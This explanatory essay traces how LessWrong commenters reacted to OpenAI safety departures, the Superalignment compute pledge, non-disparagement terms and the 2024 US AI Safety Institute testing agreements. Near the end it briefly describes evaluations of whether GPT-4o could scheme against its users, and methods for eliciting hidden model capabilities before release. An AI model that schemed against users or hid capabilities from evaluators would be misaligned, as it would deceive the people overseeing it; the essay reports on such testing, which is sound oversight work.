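# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum discussed OpenAI departures and US government testing agreements, July to September 2024

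## The forums and OpenAI's safety record before August 2024

LessWrong is a public discussion site where much of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence takes place. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In the third quarter of 2024, users of the two sites discussed three pieces of company news. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left in August for its rival Anthropic. On 29 August both companies signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the US standards agency NIST. In September OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned while the company was planning to end control by its non-profit board. Readers came to this news with a view of OpenAI formed over the previous nine months.

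### The two sites and how news reached them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well, and many of the readers he attracted shared his interest in AI. According to *LessWrong FAQ* (Ruby, 2019), a guide from the site's team, posts on almost any topic are welcome, but the front page is reserved for timeless ones, which excludes recent events. Posts about news are therefore "personal blogposts", which the default list of latest posts hides. They still appear in the feed of recent comments, which covers every post, so a new comment brings an old thread back into view.

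The Alignment Forum dates from 2018. The LessWrong team runs it on the same software and database as LessWrong, but restricts who can post directly. According to the Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), some 50 to 100 vetted members could post without review. Everyone else had to submit work for approval or post it on LessWrong, where a member might promote it to the Forum. Each Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, with an Omega symbol beside its title.

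Company news usually arrived as a link post, a short post that shares a statement or article from elsewhere for discussion. In *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, Sodium (2024) pasted the opening of Schulman's farewell note, linked to X for the rest, added two items of press coverage, and explained that there should be at least one post where people could add information as it came in. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose work also appears on LessWrong, wrote much longer commentary. His numbered weekly roundups cover dozens of AI stories, and he gave the larger OpenAI stories their own posts. Comments on a roundup are spread across all its topics, so they are a poor measure of what readers thought about any one event. News also arrived in the comment section of an older thread, where readers posted updates for months.

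The link posts on Schulman and Murati appeared on LessWrong, not on the Alignment Forum. The Forum's rule of thumb is to accept ideas that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab, and news about a company's staff or contracts does not fit that description well. The discussion took place on LessWrong, which many Forum researchers also read.

### The non-profit board and November 2023

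OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as capable as a person in all areas) benefits all humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, but the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organization and could dismiss the chief executive. Most of the directors were independent and held no equity.

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The announcement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati would take over in the interim (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples of this lack of candour. Employees protested, and Altman returned after five days, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts. Murati held the post for only a few of those days, according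 to *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024). Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, had voted for the dismissal and then publicly regretted it. He and several of the other directors involved left the board.

Forum readers in 2024 had to guess what lay behind the board's one sentence. Sworn testimony gave part of the explanation in May 2026, when early funder Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show directors that Altman had displayed a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed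 Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

Four months before the crisis, in July 2023, OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Existing methods depend on people judging what a model does, which they cannot do reliably when the model is much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. They would check this automated researcher by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them.

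OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this work. The words "to date" limited the commitment to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power then doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later. One LessWrong commenter made this point in May 2024 and could not see why people considered the commitment large. Another replied that OpenAI was so short of computing power in 2023 that giving up even this much hurt.

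A public dispute over whether OpenAI had kept the promise began in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, who agreed that the team never got anything close to 20%. Leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

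One of his sources added that nobody had ever told the team how the 20% would be calculated. The promise might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The announcement was also loose about who would use the computing power, since it dedicated it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute. On the most generous reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise in May 2024, but that is a weak defence because the company closed the team in its first year. Tech Brew repeated the accusation in April 2026, when its summary of a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman listed the pledge under the words "Safety on paper only".

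### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. In a friendly parting message, he said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike resigned immediately afterwards, at first giving almost no explanation.

Leike gave his reasons three days later in a series of posts on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and alignment among the neglected subjects. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His most widely quoted statement was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", part of which Goldman and Kahn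 (2024) used in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the team. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took their statement to mean that OpenAI would now put much more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theories about controlling later ones.

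Schulman took over what was left of the work. An interview he had given to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came out that same week, giving LessWrong readers an early chance to judge him. One commenter found it terrifying that Schulman thought AGI might be only a few years off but, when Patel pressed him for a plan, offered little beyond care and cooperation between companies. Another was more forgiving, noting that Schulman had recorded the interview before he had the new job and arguing that false confidence would have been worse.

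### How LessWrong read the resignations

The main thread was *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a link post that its author updated for several days. It opened with the remark that the reasons were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". Commenters were less cautious, and one called the resignations good news. This commenter argued that the Superalignment team had been "safety-washing" all along, a show of concern by a company that would do alignment work only where it did not slow the race for more capable models. In the commenter's view, the safety staff had already been powerless, and their leaving changed little except that outsiders could now see how little power they had.

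Someone asked how the commenter could have been so sure beforehand. The answer cited OpenAI's eager commercialisation, the November crisis and Altman's reported trillion-dollar plans for chip production, which were hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account of its safety concerns.

Another commenter suggested that OpenAI had competing factions. On this view, Sutskever, Leike and their allies wanted the team, while Altman's side also wanted it, tolerated it or saw some publicity value in it. The commenter argued that a company interested only in appearances would have courted policymakers, most of whom had never heard of Superalignment, instead of paying for niche policy research. The commenter thought OpenAI had drifted towards safety-washing under commercial pressure and after the safety faction lost power, and that a different result in November might have prevented this. The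 first commenter accepted nearly all of this but thought it made no practical difference, because if one faction can drive out the other and then cut its work, its motives are the company's motives.

The two accounts differed on whether OpenAI's conduct had ever been open to change, and Kahn's sources don't settle the question. Five said the team's trouble over computing power grew worse after the November crisis, as the factional account would predict. Another said the team had had this trouble from the start, which fits the harsher account. The factional account seems better because it can explain both reports, but by May it gave no more reason for optimism than the harsher one.

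One commenter counted seven safety-focused people who had left OpenAI since the board crisis and worried that nobody would remain to object "when things really heat up". OpenAI had fired two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over alleged leaks, and Izmailov had since joined Anthropic.

### Non-disparagement agreements and the "right to warn"

A second discovery that May affected how far readers could trust what departing employees said. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported on 17 May that OpenAI's exit paperwork barred former staff for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the ban existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign.

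Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The LessWrong poster was unconvinced, arguing that the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out. Commenters noticed that Altman spoke of "potential" cancellation, while the contract said that the units "shall be cancelled". No one in the thread could produce a legal opinion on whether the terms would hold up in court.

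Agreements not to criticise OpenAI made resignation letters much harder to interpret for people used to reading them closely, because a departing employee's silence might now reflect either contentment or a contract. One commenter argued that praise was still informative, since such an agreement does not oblige anybody to say that the company is on the right track, as Sutskever roughly had. Others suspected that the praise came from pressure or from politeness towards former colleagues.

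On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter that became known as the "right to warn" letter. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Their last demand, the contentious one, was that companies not punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

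Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, leaving them with less influence than before. Aschenbrenner's account counted against this objection. He said that he had taken a memo about weak security to OpenAI's board, and that the company later told him the memo was why it had fired him rather than just warned him. This was only his side, and OpenAI's stated reason was the leak. But if he was right, raising concerns internally could also get an employee fired.

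The signatories wrote that employees had to play this part because government oversight was lacking. California was then considering a bill, SB 1047, that would have provided some oversight by requiring developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The bill was before the legislature all summer. As of 29 August, a vote was due within days, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). The governor vetoed the bill a month later.

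## John Schulman's move from OpenAI to Anthropic

John Schulman announced on X on the evening of Monday 5 August 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*. Some accounts give the date as 6 August because it was already that day in Europe. Schulman had run what remained of OpenAI's long-term alignment work for less than three months.

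### The announcement

Schulman helped found OpenAI in 2015, shortly after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic* reports that he led the ChatGPT model's post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. According to Futurism, he was already leading alignment for products such as ChatGPT when Leike's resignation in May put him in the company's top safety position. He also sat on the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had created that month to advise its board on critical safety decisions.

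Schulman told colleagues in a note that he was leaving to concentrate more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. At Anthropic he expected to gain new perspectives and work with people "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it, and that his decision was a personal one. Altman replied by calling him "a brilliant researcher" and a great friend to everyone at the company, according to *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

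A few hours later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced a sabbatical until the end of the year, his first real break since co-founding the company nine years earlier. The Information reported both moves along with the departure of Peter Deng, a vice-president who led work on consumer products. Its reporters thought the three moves were unrelated, but also saw them as a sign that OpenAI's leadership had not settled since the November crisis. The news looked more like a walkout than it was, because Deng had already left "in recent months", as an OpenAI spokesperson told the South China Morning Post.

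Schulman's exit left three of the eleven founders at OpenAI: Altman, the researcher Wojciech Zaremba, and Brockman, who was on leave.

### Sodium's link post

Sodium published a link post on LessWrong on 6 August that quoted Schulman's denial in full. Sodium offered no opinion on whether to believe it. The first update added Brockman's message, which ended with the words "we still have a safe AGI to build".

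Sodium updated the post a second time six months later, when Schulman left Anthropic too. Sodium pasted in Schulman's new note and lengthened the title, which now ends "[and then left Anthropic again for Thinking Machines]".

### Mowshowitz's doubts about the stated reason

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote admiringly of Schulman in that week's roundup, under the heading "Goodbye to OpenAI". Schulman's interview with Dwarkesh Patel had impressed Mowshowitz, who thought more of him after the two talked and Schulman asked for his feedback. After Sutskever and Leike left, Mowshowitz had considered Schulman a very good choice to carry on their work.

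He first asked whether Schulman had done the right thing, and answered "We can't know". He had no private information that would settle it, but he found the "cover story" implausible. He argued that the head of safety at OpenAI was in a unique position to make a difference there, and that Schulman, as a co-founder whom the leadership trusted, could also win support for safety work and act as a counterweight to other interests. If anybody had a good argument for working at OpenAI despite everything, he argued, it was Schulman. A wish to do hands-on technical work did not seem to him enough to outweigh this, since a co-founder could presumably have done such work at OpenAI.

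Mowshowitz then considered that OpenAI might have stopped Schulman from doing technical work or denied him the support he needed for it. He wrote that this would be "a major blackpill", forum slang for a reason to despair, even for someone who already thought as badly of OpenAI as he did. If Mowshowitz was right, either Schulman had withheld his real reason for leaving, or the reason he gave was true and reflected worse on the company than his note suggested.

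A third possibility is that Schulman meant what he wrote. Mowshowitz showed that Schulman could have done a great deal of good by staying, but this casts doubt on the stated reason only if Schulman was choosing the job in which he could do the most good. He had described a personal decision about how he wanted to spend his time. The head of safety at a large company manages people, sits on committees and argues over budgets. OpenAI could have let him give up those duties, but much of the influence that Mowshowitz wanted him to keep would then have passed to his replacement. Anthropic could offer technical work without those duties, and Leike was already there.

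The sentence about the leadership's commitment to alignment research is harder to accept, because Kahn's sources had said the Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised. Both accounts could be true if Schulman was counting work that makes current products behave well, his own field, as alignment research. Mowshowitz objected to this broad usage elsewhere in the roundup. After OpenAI replied to a letter from several US senators, he accused the company of counting work on its current models towards the 20% it had pledged for controlling much smarter ones.

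Schulman may also have held back criticism out of politeness. OpenAI told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they bound both sides, and confirmed that it would not cancel vested equity. Mowshowitz noticed, however, that the company had not affirmed former employees' right to sell their shares, so a departing founder could still have had money at stake, as well as friends on the staff. These concerns might explain why Schulman would stay silent about any complaints, but they explain less well why he volunteered a flat denial when he could have given only his reasons for leaving.

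The evidence available in August 2024 better supported the plain reading of Schulman's statement. Mowshowitz was right that Schulman never explained why he had to change companies to return to technical work, but Mowshowitz had only a general distrust of OpenAI to suggest another reason.

### The forecast on Brockman's return

Mowshowitz was also suspicious of Brockman's sabbatical. He thought Brockman badly needed a rest but was not the kind of person to choose such a long one, and he said that people who took breaks like this, especially at OpenAI, often did not come back.

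Mowshowitz asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how often people return from such sabbaticals. Its first answer was 30% to 50%, with a higher rate for co-founders. After he told it that another co-founder had quit the same day and gave it the rest of the context, its estimate rose to 40% to 60%. He cited no data behind these figures. Early traders on Manifold, a forecasting site where users bet play money, put the chance of a return at 53%. Mowshowitz called that reasonable but said he would sell if he had to trade.

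Suppose a share in this market pays 1 if Brockman returns and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.53 corresponds to a 53% chance. A seller collects 0.53 now and owes 1 if he returns. If the seller puts the chance of a return at *p*, the expected profit is 0.53 − *p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.53. Mowshowitz did not give his own figure, but at 45%, for example, he would have expected to gain 0.08 a share.

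Brockman returned on 12 November, about three months after he left and before the date he had given. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns to ChatGPT maker* (2024) quoted his post on X, "longest vacation of my life complete". Someone who sold at 0.53 would have lost 0.47 a share. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower scores are better. The market's 53% scores 0.22, the illustrative 45% scores 0.30, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

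These differences are too small to discredit anyone, and one event is weak evidence about a forecast so close to even. Mowshowitz was also not alone in his doubts. Palazzolo, in *What OpenAI's Leadership Team Is Missing*, recalled that the break had set off speculation that Brockman might not return. By October OpenAI's senior leaders expected him back, and The Information questioned whether he could coexist with Altman. Apparently he could, since he was still president and the public face of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, when Thompson (2026) introduced him in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026.

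Brockman returned from his break, as he had said he would. That is slight evidence for taking the statements made that August at face value, though a promise to return by a certain date is much easier to check than an account of one's motives.

### Kokotajlo's count of the safety staff

On 26 August, three weeks after Schulman's announcement, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork. He said that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety, meaning ways to ensure that a future AGI does not cause a catastrophe, and that about 16 were left. The "nearly half" in the headline refers to the loss of about 14 of the 30, or 47%.

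This was Kokotajlo's own estimate, in round numbers. He had resigned in April, so he was not at the company for most of the departures, though he still had friends there. Goldman named ten of those who had left, including Schulman, Sutskever and Leike. Adding Kokotajlo makes eleven, which leaves about three unnamed. The total also depends on who counts as AGI safety staff. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work on other teams, and that other employees worked on the safety of current models.

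OpenAI did not comment at first. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and confident in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", and agreed that rigorous debate about the dangers was crucial. The spokesperson did not deny Kokotajlo's figure or offer a different one. OpenAI could easily have corrected a badly wrong number, so his estimate was probably close.

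His explanation for the departures is less well supported than his count. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said, as OpenAI turned towards products and commerce. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. But he could not speak for everyone who had left, and he only suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it. One person on the list had publicly denied leaving for lack of support. Schulman is rightly counted among the safety staff who left OpenAI, but nothing in his own account indicates that he had given up on the company.

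Departures continued in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned. He gave limits on what he could publish as one reason, which supports Kokotajlo's complaint. In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete reported on the Effective Altruism Forum about the Safety and Security Committee, on which Schulman had sat. Five of the committee's original members were staff with technical or safety roles, and only two, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still at OpenAI in the same or similar positions.

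### From Anthropic to Thinking Machines

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. He confirmed in February 2025 that he had left, writing that he had enjoyed the research environment and the people but had chosen another opportunity he found "extremely compelling". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company was sad to see him go but fully supported the decision, according to Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has left Anthropic after less than a year*.

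Schulman then joined a start-up, later named Thinking Machines Lab, that Mira Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reported the move, citing two anonymous sources, and found no clear reason for it. At the time, the company had not announced a name or a definite product.

He has stayed there much longer than he stayed at Anthropic. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) introduced him in September 2026 as the company's chief scientist. By then, several of his colleagues had returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described one group that returned in January. Lilian Weng, who had sat on OpenAI's safety committee with Schulman, followed in July.

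This history fits poorly with the plain reading, that Schulman moved to deepen his focus on alignment. Someone with that aim would not usually leave one of the main centres of alignment research within half a year for a start-up without a product. Alignment is not the start-up's main business either. In *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab gave its mission as building "AI that extends human will and judgment" and released the full weights of a large model for anyone to download and modify. Many on LessWrong consider releasing weights dangerous, and the roundup in which Mowshowitz discussed Schulman's move had a section headed "Open Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This". Schulman also said he wanted a new chapter with more technical work, which fits his later career better, though a chief scientist may also spend much of his time managing.

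Schulman's later decision to work for Murati is evidence against the suspicion that he left OpenAI because its leaders denied alignment research the resources it needed. Kahn's sources had named Murati among the executives involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. If those refusals had driven Schulman out, he would hardly have gone to work for her six months later. He could still have had another grievance, though nothing he has said points to one. It might have been against Altman, whom some people on social media were already blaming for the departures in August 2024. Most likely, Schulman was truthful when he denied leaving over a lack of support for alignment research, and alignment mattered less to the move than his note implied.

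## The August 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute

About 1 August 2024, a few days before Schulman announced his departure, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was keeping its promise to put 20% of its computing power into safety work, that it was working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to give the institute early access to its models, and that staff should feel free to raise concerns. In that week's roundup on LessWrong, Mowshowitz called the claim about early access "excellent news", but added that it was "cheap talk" until OpenAI signed something. He also noticed that Altman had not mentioned the UK AI Safety Institute, the British government's testing body, although Google and Anthropic had already arranged to share models with it.

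Within a week, people were writing as if OpenAI had made a commitment. Mowshowitz corrected them in his next roundup, under the heading "Exact Words". Altman had said only that the company was working on an agreement, and even when everyone acts in good faith, Mowshowitz wrote, "nothing is done until everything is done". The exact wording mattered because Altman, in his first claim, had turned the superalignment pledge into one for "safety efforts" in general. The testing agreement was signed within the month.

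### The terms

On 29 August the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company, recording what the two sides intended to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release. It would also research with the companies how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. It planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the UK institute.

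Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said they would let the institute rigorously test the company's models before widespread deployment, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped other countries would build on the arrangement, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024).

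The institute was new, and its mandate came from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, which a later president could withdraw. That summer, more than 40 technology organisations, including OpenAI, had asked Congress to establish the institute by law. Anthropic had not signed their letter. Clark said this was a matter of priorities and that the company had come very close to signing. Mowshowitz asked in response why it didn't sign now.

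Forum readers knew Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, well. He had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and written for the Alignment Forum for years. His presence partly addressed the worry about whether a government body would understand what it was testing, but not the worry about whether it could hire enough experts. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that leading researchers in private companies could earn nearly $1 million a year, far more than a government agency normally pays, and that NIST was reportedly underfunded.

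### What the announcement left out

NIST did not publish the memorandums. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The public therefore had only the press release, which did not define a "major" model, say how long the institute would have before a release, or say that the institute could delay a release. Haven noted that the press release also did not specify consequences for a company that disregarded the results or a standard for deciding which findings called for action.

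The timing of access matters because a company can hand over a model at different stages. LessWrong users had argued about this earlier in the summer, after a press report that OpenAI had rushed its own tests of GPT-4o, which it released in May. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments and often posts about them on LessWrong, did not think skipping the final version was necessarily a big problem. He argued that a company could test a slightly earlier version if it left a safety buffer by acting on warning signs well short of the dangerous level. The last stage of training would then be unlikely to take the model past that level. One user preferred an unhurried test of a model 90% of the way through training to a hurried test of the finished one. Another replied that the earlier version would more likely have had 80% of its initial training and only 70% of its post-training,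 and that the missing 30% of post-training might be significant.

Testers also need to draw out a model's abilities. In a later LessWrong thread, a commenter wanted evaluators to be able to fine-tune models (train them a little further on chosen examples), because this can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Someone who tested models for dangerous biological knowledge reported getting the most alarming answers in open-ended conversations, when drawing on all of their expertise. A fixed set of multiple-choice questions would have missed much of this. An institute with a chat window and a few days would learn much less than one with several weeks and permission to fine-tune, and the announcement did not rule out either arrangement.

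Haven recalled that Clark had told Politico in April that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". She described a trade-off in how testing is designed. If companies only have to submit their models, testing hardly disrupts their schedules, but it is less thorough than a continuing exchange between testers and developers, which takes both sides more time.

### The case for voluntary testing

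Mowshowitz set out his case on 8 August, three weeks before the signing, while discussing the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that OpenAI had endorsed. The bill would have authorised the institute by law and tasked it with writing voluntary standards and tests. He thought the bill could be much better but was probably worth having, and his reasons apply equally to the agreements.

A voluntary system would let the government see more of what the companies were building and give officials a chance to develop tools and expertise before they urgently needed them. Mowshowitz wrote that if OpenAI cooperated and another company with a comparable model, such as Meta, refused, the public and the government would have a strong signal that they were dealing with "a hostile force". The government could later make the system less voluntary, in response to such a refusal or for some other reason.

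The argument from refusal is clever but depends on outsiders being able to tell cooperation from its appearance. They can easily spot a company that declines to sign, but if the terms are secret, they can't easily spot one that signs and then hands over a model two days before launch. The argument about expertise is stronger, since officials learn from testing regardless of what the companies do with the results. It also addresses a common objection to binding rules, that governments don't know enough to write them.

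Mowshowitz was comparing the bill with no federal action, which he had expected from 2024. He acknowledged the worry that a weak measure might prevent a better one, but did not think it outweighed the benefits.

### The case against

Mowshowitz also supplied much of the material for the opposing case. He found nothing in the Senate bill that would stop a company from ignoring the standards. Under the agreements as announced, a company could likewise release a model the day after the institute reported a serious danger in it.

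Mowshowitz had explained why this matters a week earlier, when he attacked a letter from Anthropic about SB 1047, the California safety bill. He read the letter as asking for no enforcement before a catastrophe, and for only people with the ordinary right to sue, not the state's attorney general, to be able to go to court after one. He objected that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which for the worst disasters is far less than the damage. "You cannot pay anything if you are already dead," he added. His sources told him that Anthropic's proposals differed from the letter, so this may not have been the company's position. His argument still counts against any scheme in which nobody outside the company can stop a release.

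Others had suggested that bad results on the institute's tests should have legal consequences, whereas under the August agreements they led to feedback. Nick Whitaker, in a policy plan for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wanted the institute to evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. If it found sufficiently dangerous abilities, the government would restrict exports of the model. Mowshowitz agreed with this and argued that the restriction must also cover publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone abroad could then download them.

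The fear that voluntary testing would displace binding law is harder to assess. Mowshowitz described how this could happen when he discussed a weaker version of SB 1047. He wrote that a limited law lets politicians point to something they have done and relieves the pressure to do more, unless new information reveals an urgent problem. He saw this partly as an advantage of the weaker bill, because it lowered the risk of overregulation. For someone who thinks much stronger rules are needed, the same effect is a drawback. GZERO Media (2024), reviewing government efforts on AI a few days after the signing, called the voluntary agreements "perhaps its biggest win", which suggests that such agreements could earn considerable credit.

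In the same roundup as his attack on Anthropic's letter, Mowshowitz doubted that an obvious warning would come in time to prompt action. By the time one came, he argued, someone might have irreversibly released a dangerous model's weights, or governments might be in a race they felt unable to leave. If he was right, voluntary testing could become the basis for stronger rules, as he hoped, only if lawmakers acted before anything went badly wrong.

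The two arguments differ on what would have happened without the agreements. If nothing would have taken their place, they were an improvement, since the government learns something from test results even when a company can ignore them. But they could have done more harm than good if they made a binding law less likely, and California was close to passing such a law in August 2024.

### Altman's preference for national action

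Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements in the context of the growing push for regulation, including California's SB 1047. Altman welcomed the agreement on X and wrote that, for many reasons he did not list, "we think it's important that this happens at a national level". OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 earlier that month, also arguing that the federal government should handle such matters.

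There are good reasons for testing to be national, but they are not reasons to oppose SB 1047. Some of the most worrying abilities concern weapons, and federal agencies have knowledge about weapons that a state does not. Companies would also rather prepare a model for one American tester than for several. As Mowshowitz had pointed out, the only testing the bill required was internal testing by developers, and it did not make them wait for official permission to release a model. California could have required a safety plan without interfering with the tests run by the institute in Washington, or the institute interfering with the plan.

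Mowshowitz already distrusted Altman's appeals to national interest. In a late July article in *The Washington Post*, Altman had presented AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states. Mowshowitz complained that the article left out the danger of people losing control of AI, which Altman had once acknowledged, and that one of its proposals would turn the safety institutes into centres for making AI more capable. "If the mask was ever on, it is now off," he wrote. A LessWrong commenter thought instead that the nationalism was itself the mask, and that Altman had chosen it because it would sell. On that reading, the closing line of Altman's post about the agreement, "US needs to continue to lead!", is better evidence about his audience in Washington than about his motives.

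### OpenAI's record on GPT-4o

The value of a voluntary agreement depends on whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. Stein-Perlman had been checking whether OpenAI kept one such promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities before release, promised a public scorecard rating each model's risk in every category the company tracked, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards.

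When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it said the model did not score above medium in any category, but it did not give a rating for each one. In late July, a "Risk Scorecard" section appeared on the model's page, with a note dating it to 8 May. The section rated the overall risk medium and explained that the overall rating is the highest rating in any category. Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* (2024) that this was not what the company had promised.

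The new section added almost nothing to the statement from May. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The May statement was consistent with any combination of low and medium ratings, which allows 2⁴ = 16 possible scorecards. An overall rating of medium rules out only the scorecard in which every category is low. The remaining 15 include one in which the model is a medium risk only for persuasion and one in which it is a medium risk in all four categories. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI had never decided on some of the ratings, though his complaint did not depend on this.

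OpenAI had also promised the White House that it would publish the safety tests it ran on major new models, but it had so far published nothing about how it tested GPT-4o. Stein-Perlman was most frustrated that the company took credit for following its framework without admitting any gap. He wrote that it would probably have been fine if OpenAI had said it was behind schedule and explained its plan.

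Five days later OpenAI published a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, with most of what Stein-Perlman had asked for. He updated his post to thank the company. In *GPT-4o system card* (2024) he welcomed the details but noted that the outside tests came after release. METR, an independent evaluator, had run the model on 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared the results with those of people working under time limits. Apollo Research, another evaluator, used 14 tasks to see whether the model could reason about itself and others well enough to scheme against its users, and concluded that catastrophic scheming was unlikely. Stein-Perlman called testing after release better than nothing, but wrote that testing before deployment "would be much better". The agreements signed three weeks later provided for such testing.

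Before he had taken account of the system card, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's choices had been reasonable in practice, because GPT-4o was not a big advance on GPT-4. He also thought that a company making exceptions to its safety rules must say so openly. Both views seem fair. OpenAI eventually kept most of its promise, nearly three months late and after public complaints. The case involves one company and a model that few people thought dangerous, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a bad result threatened an important launch.

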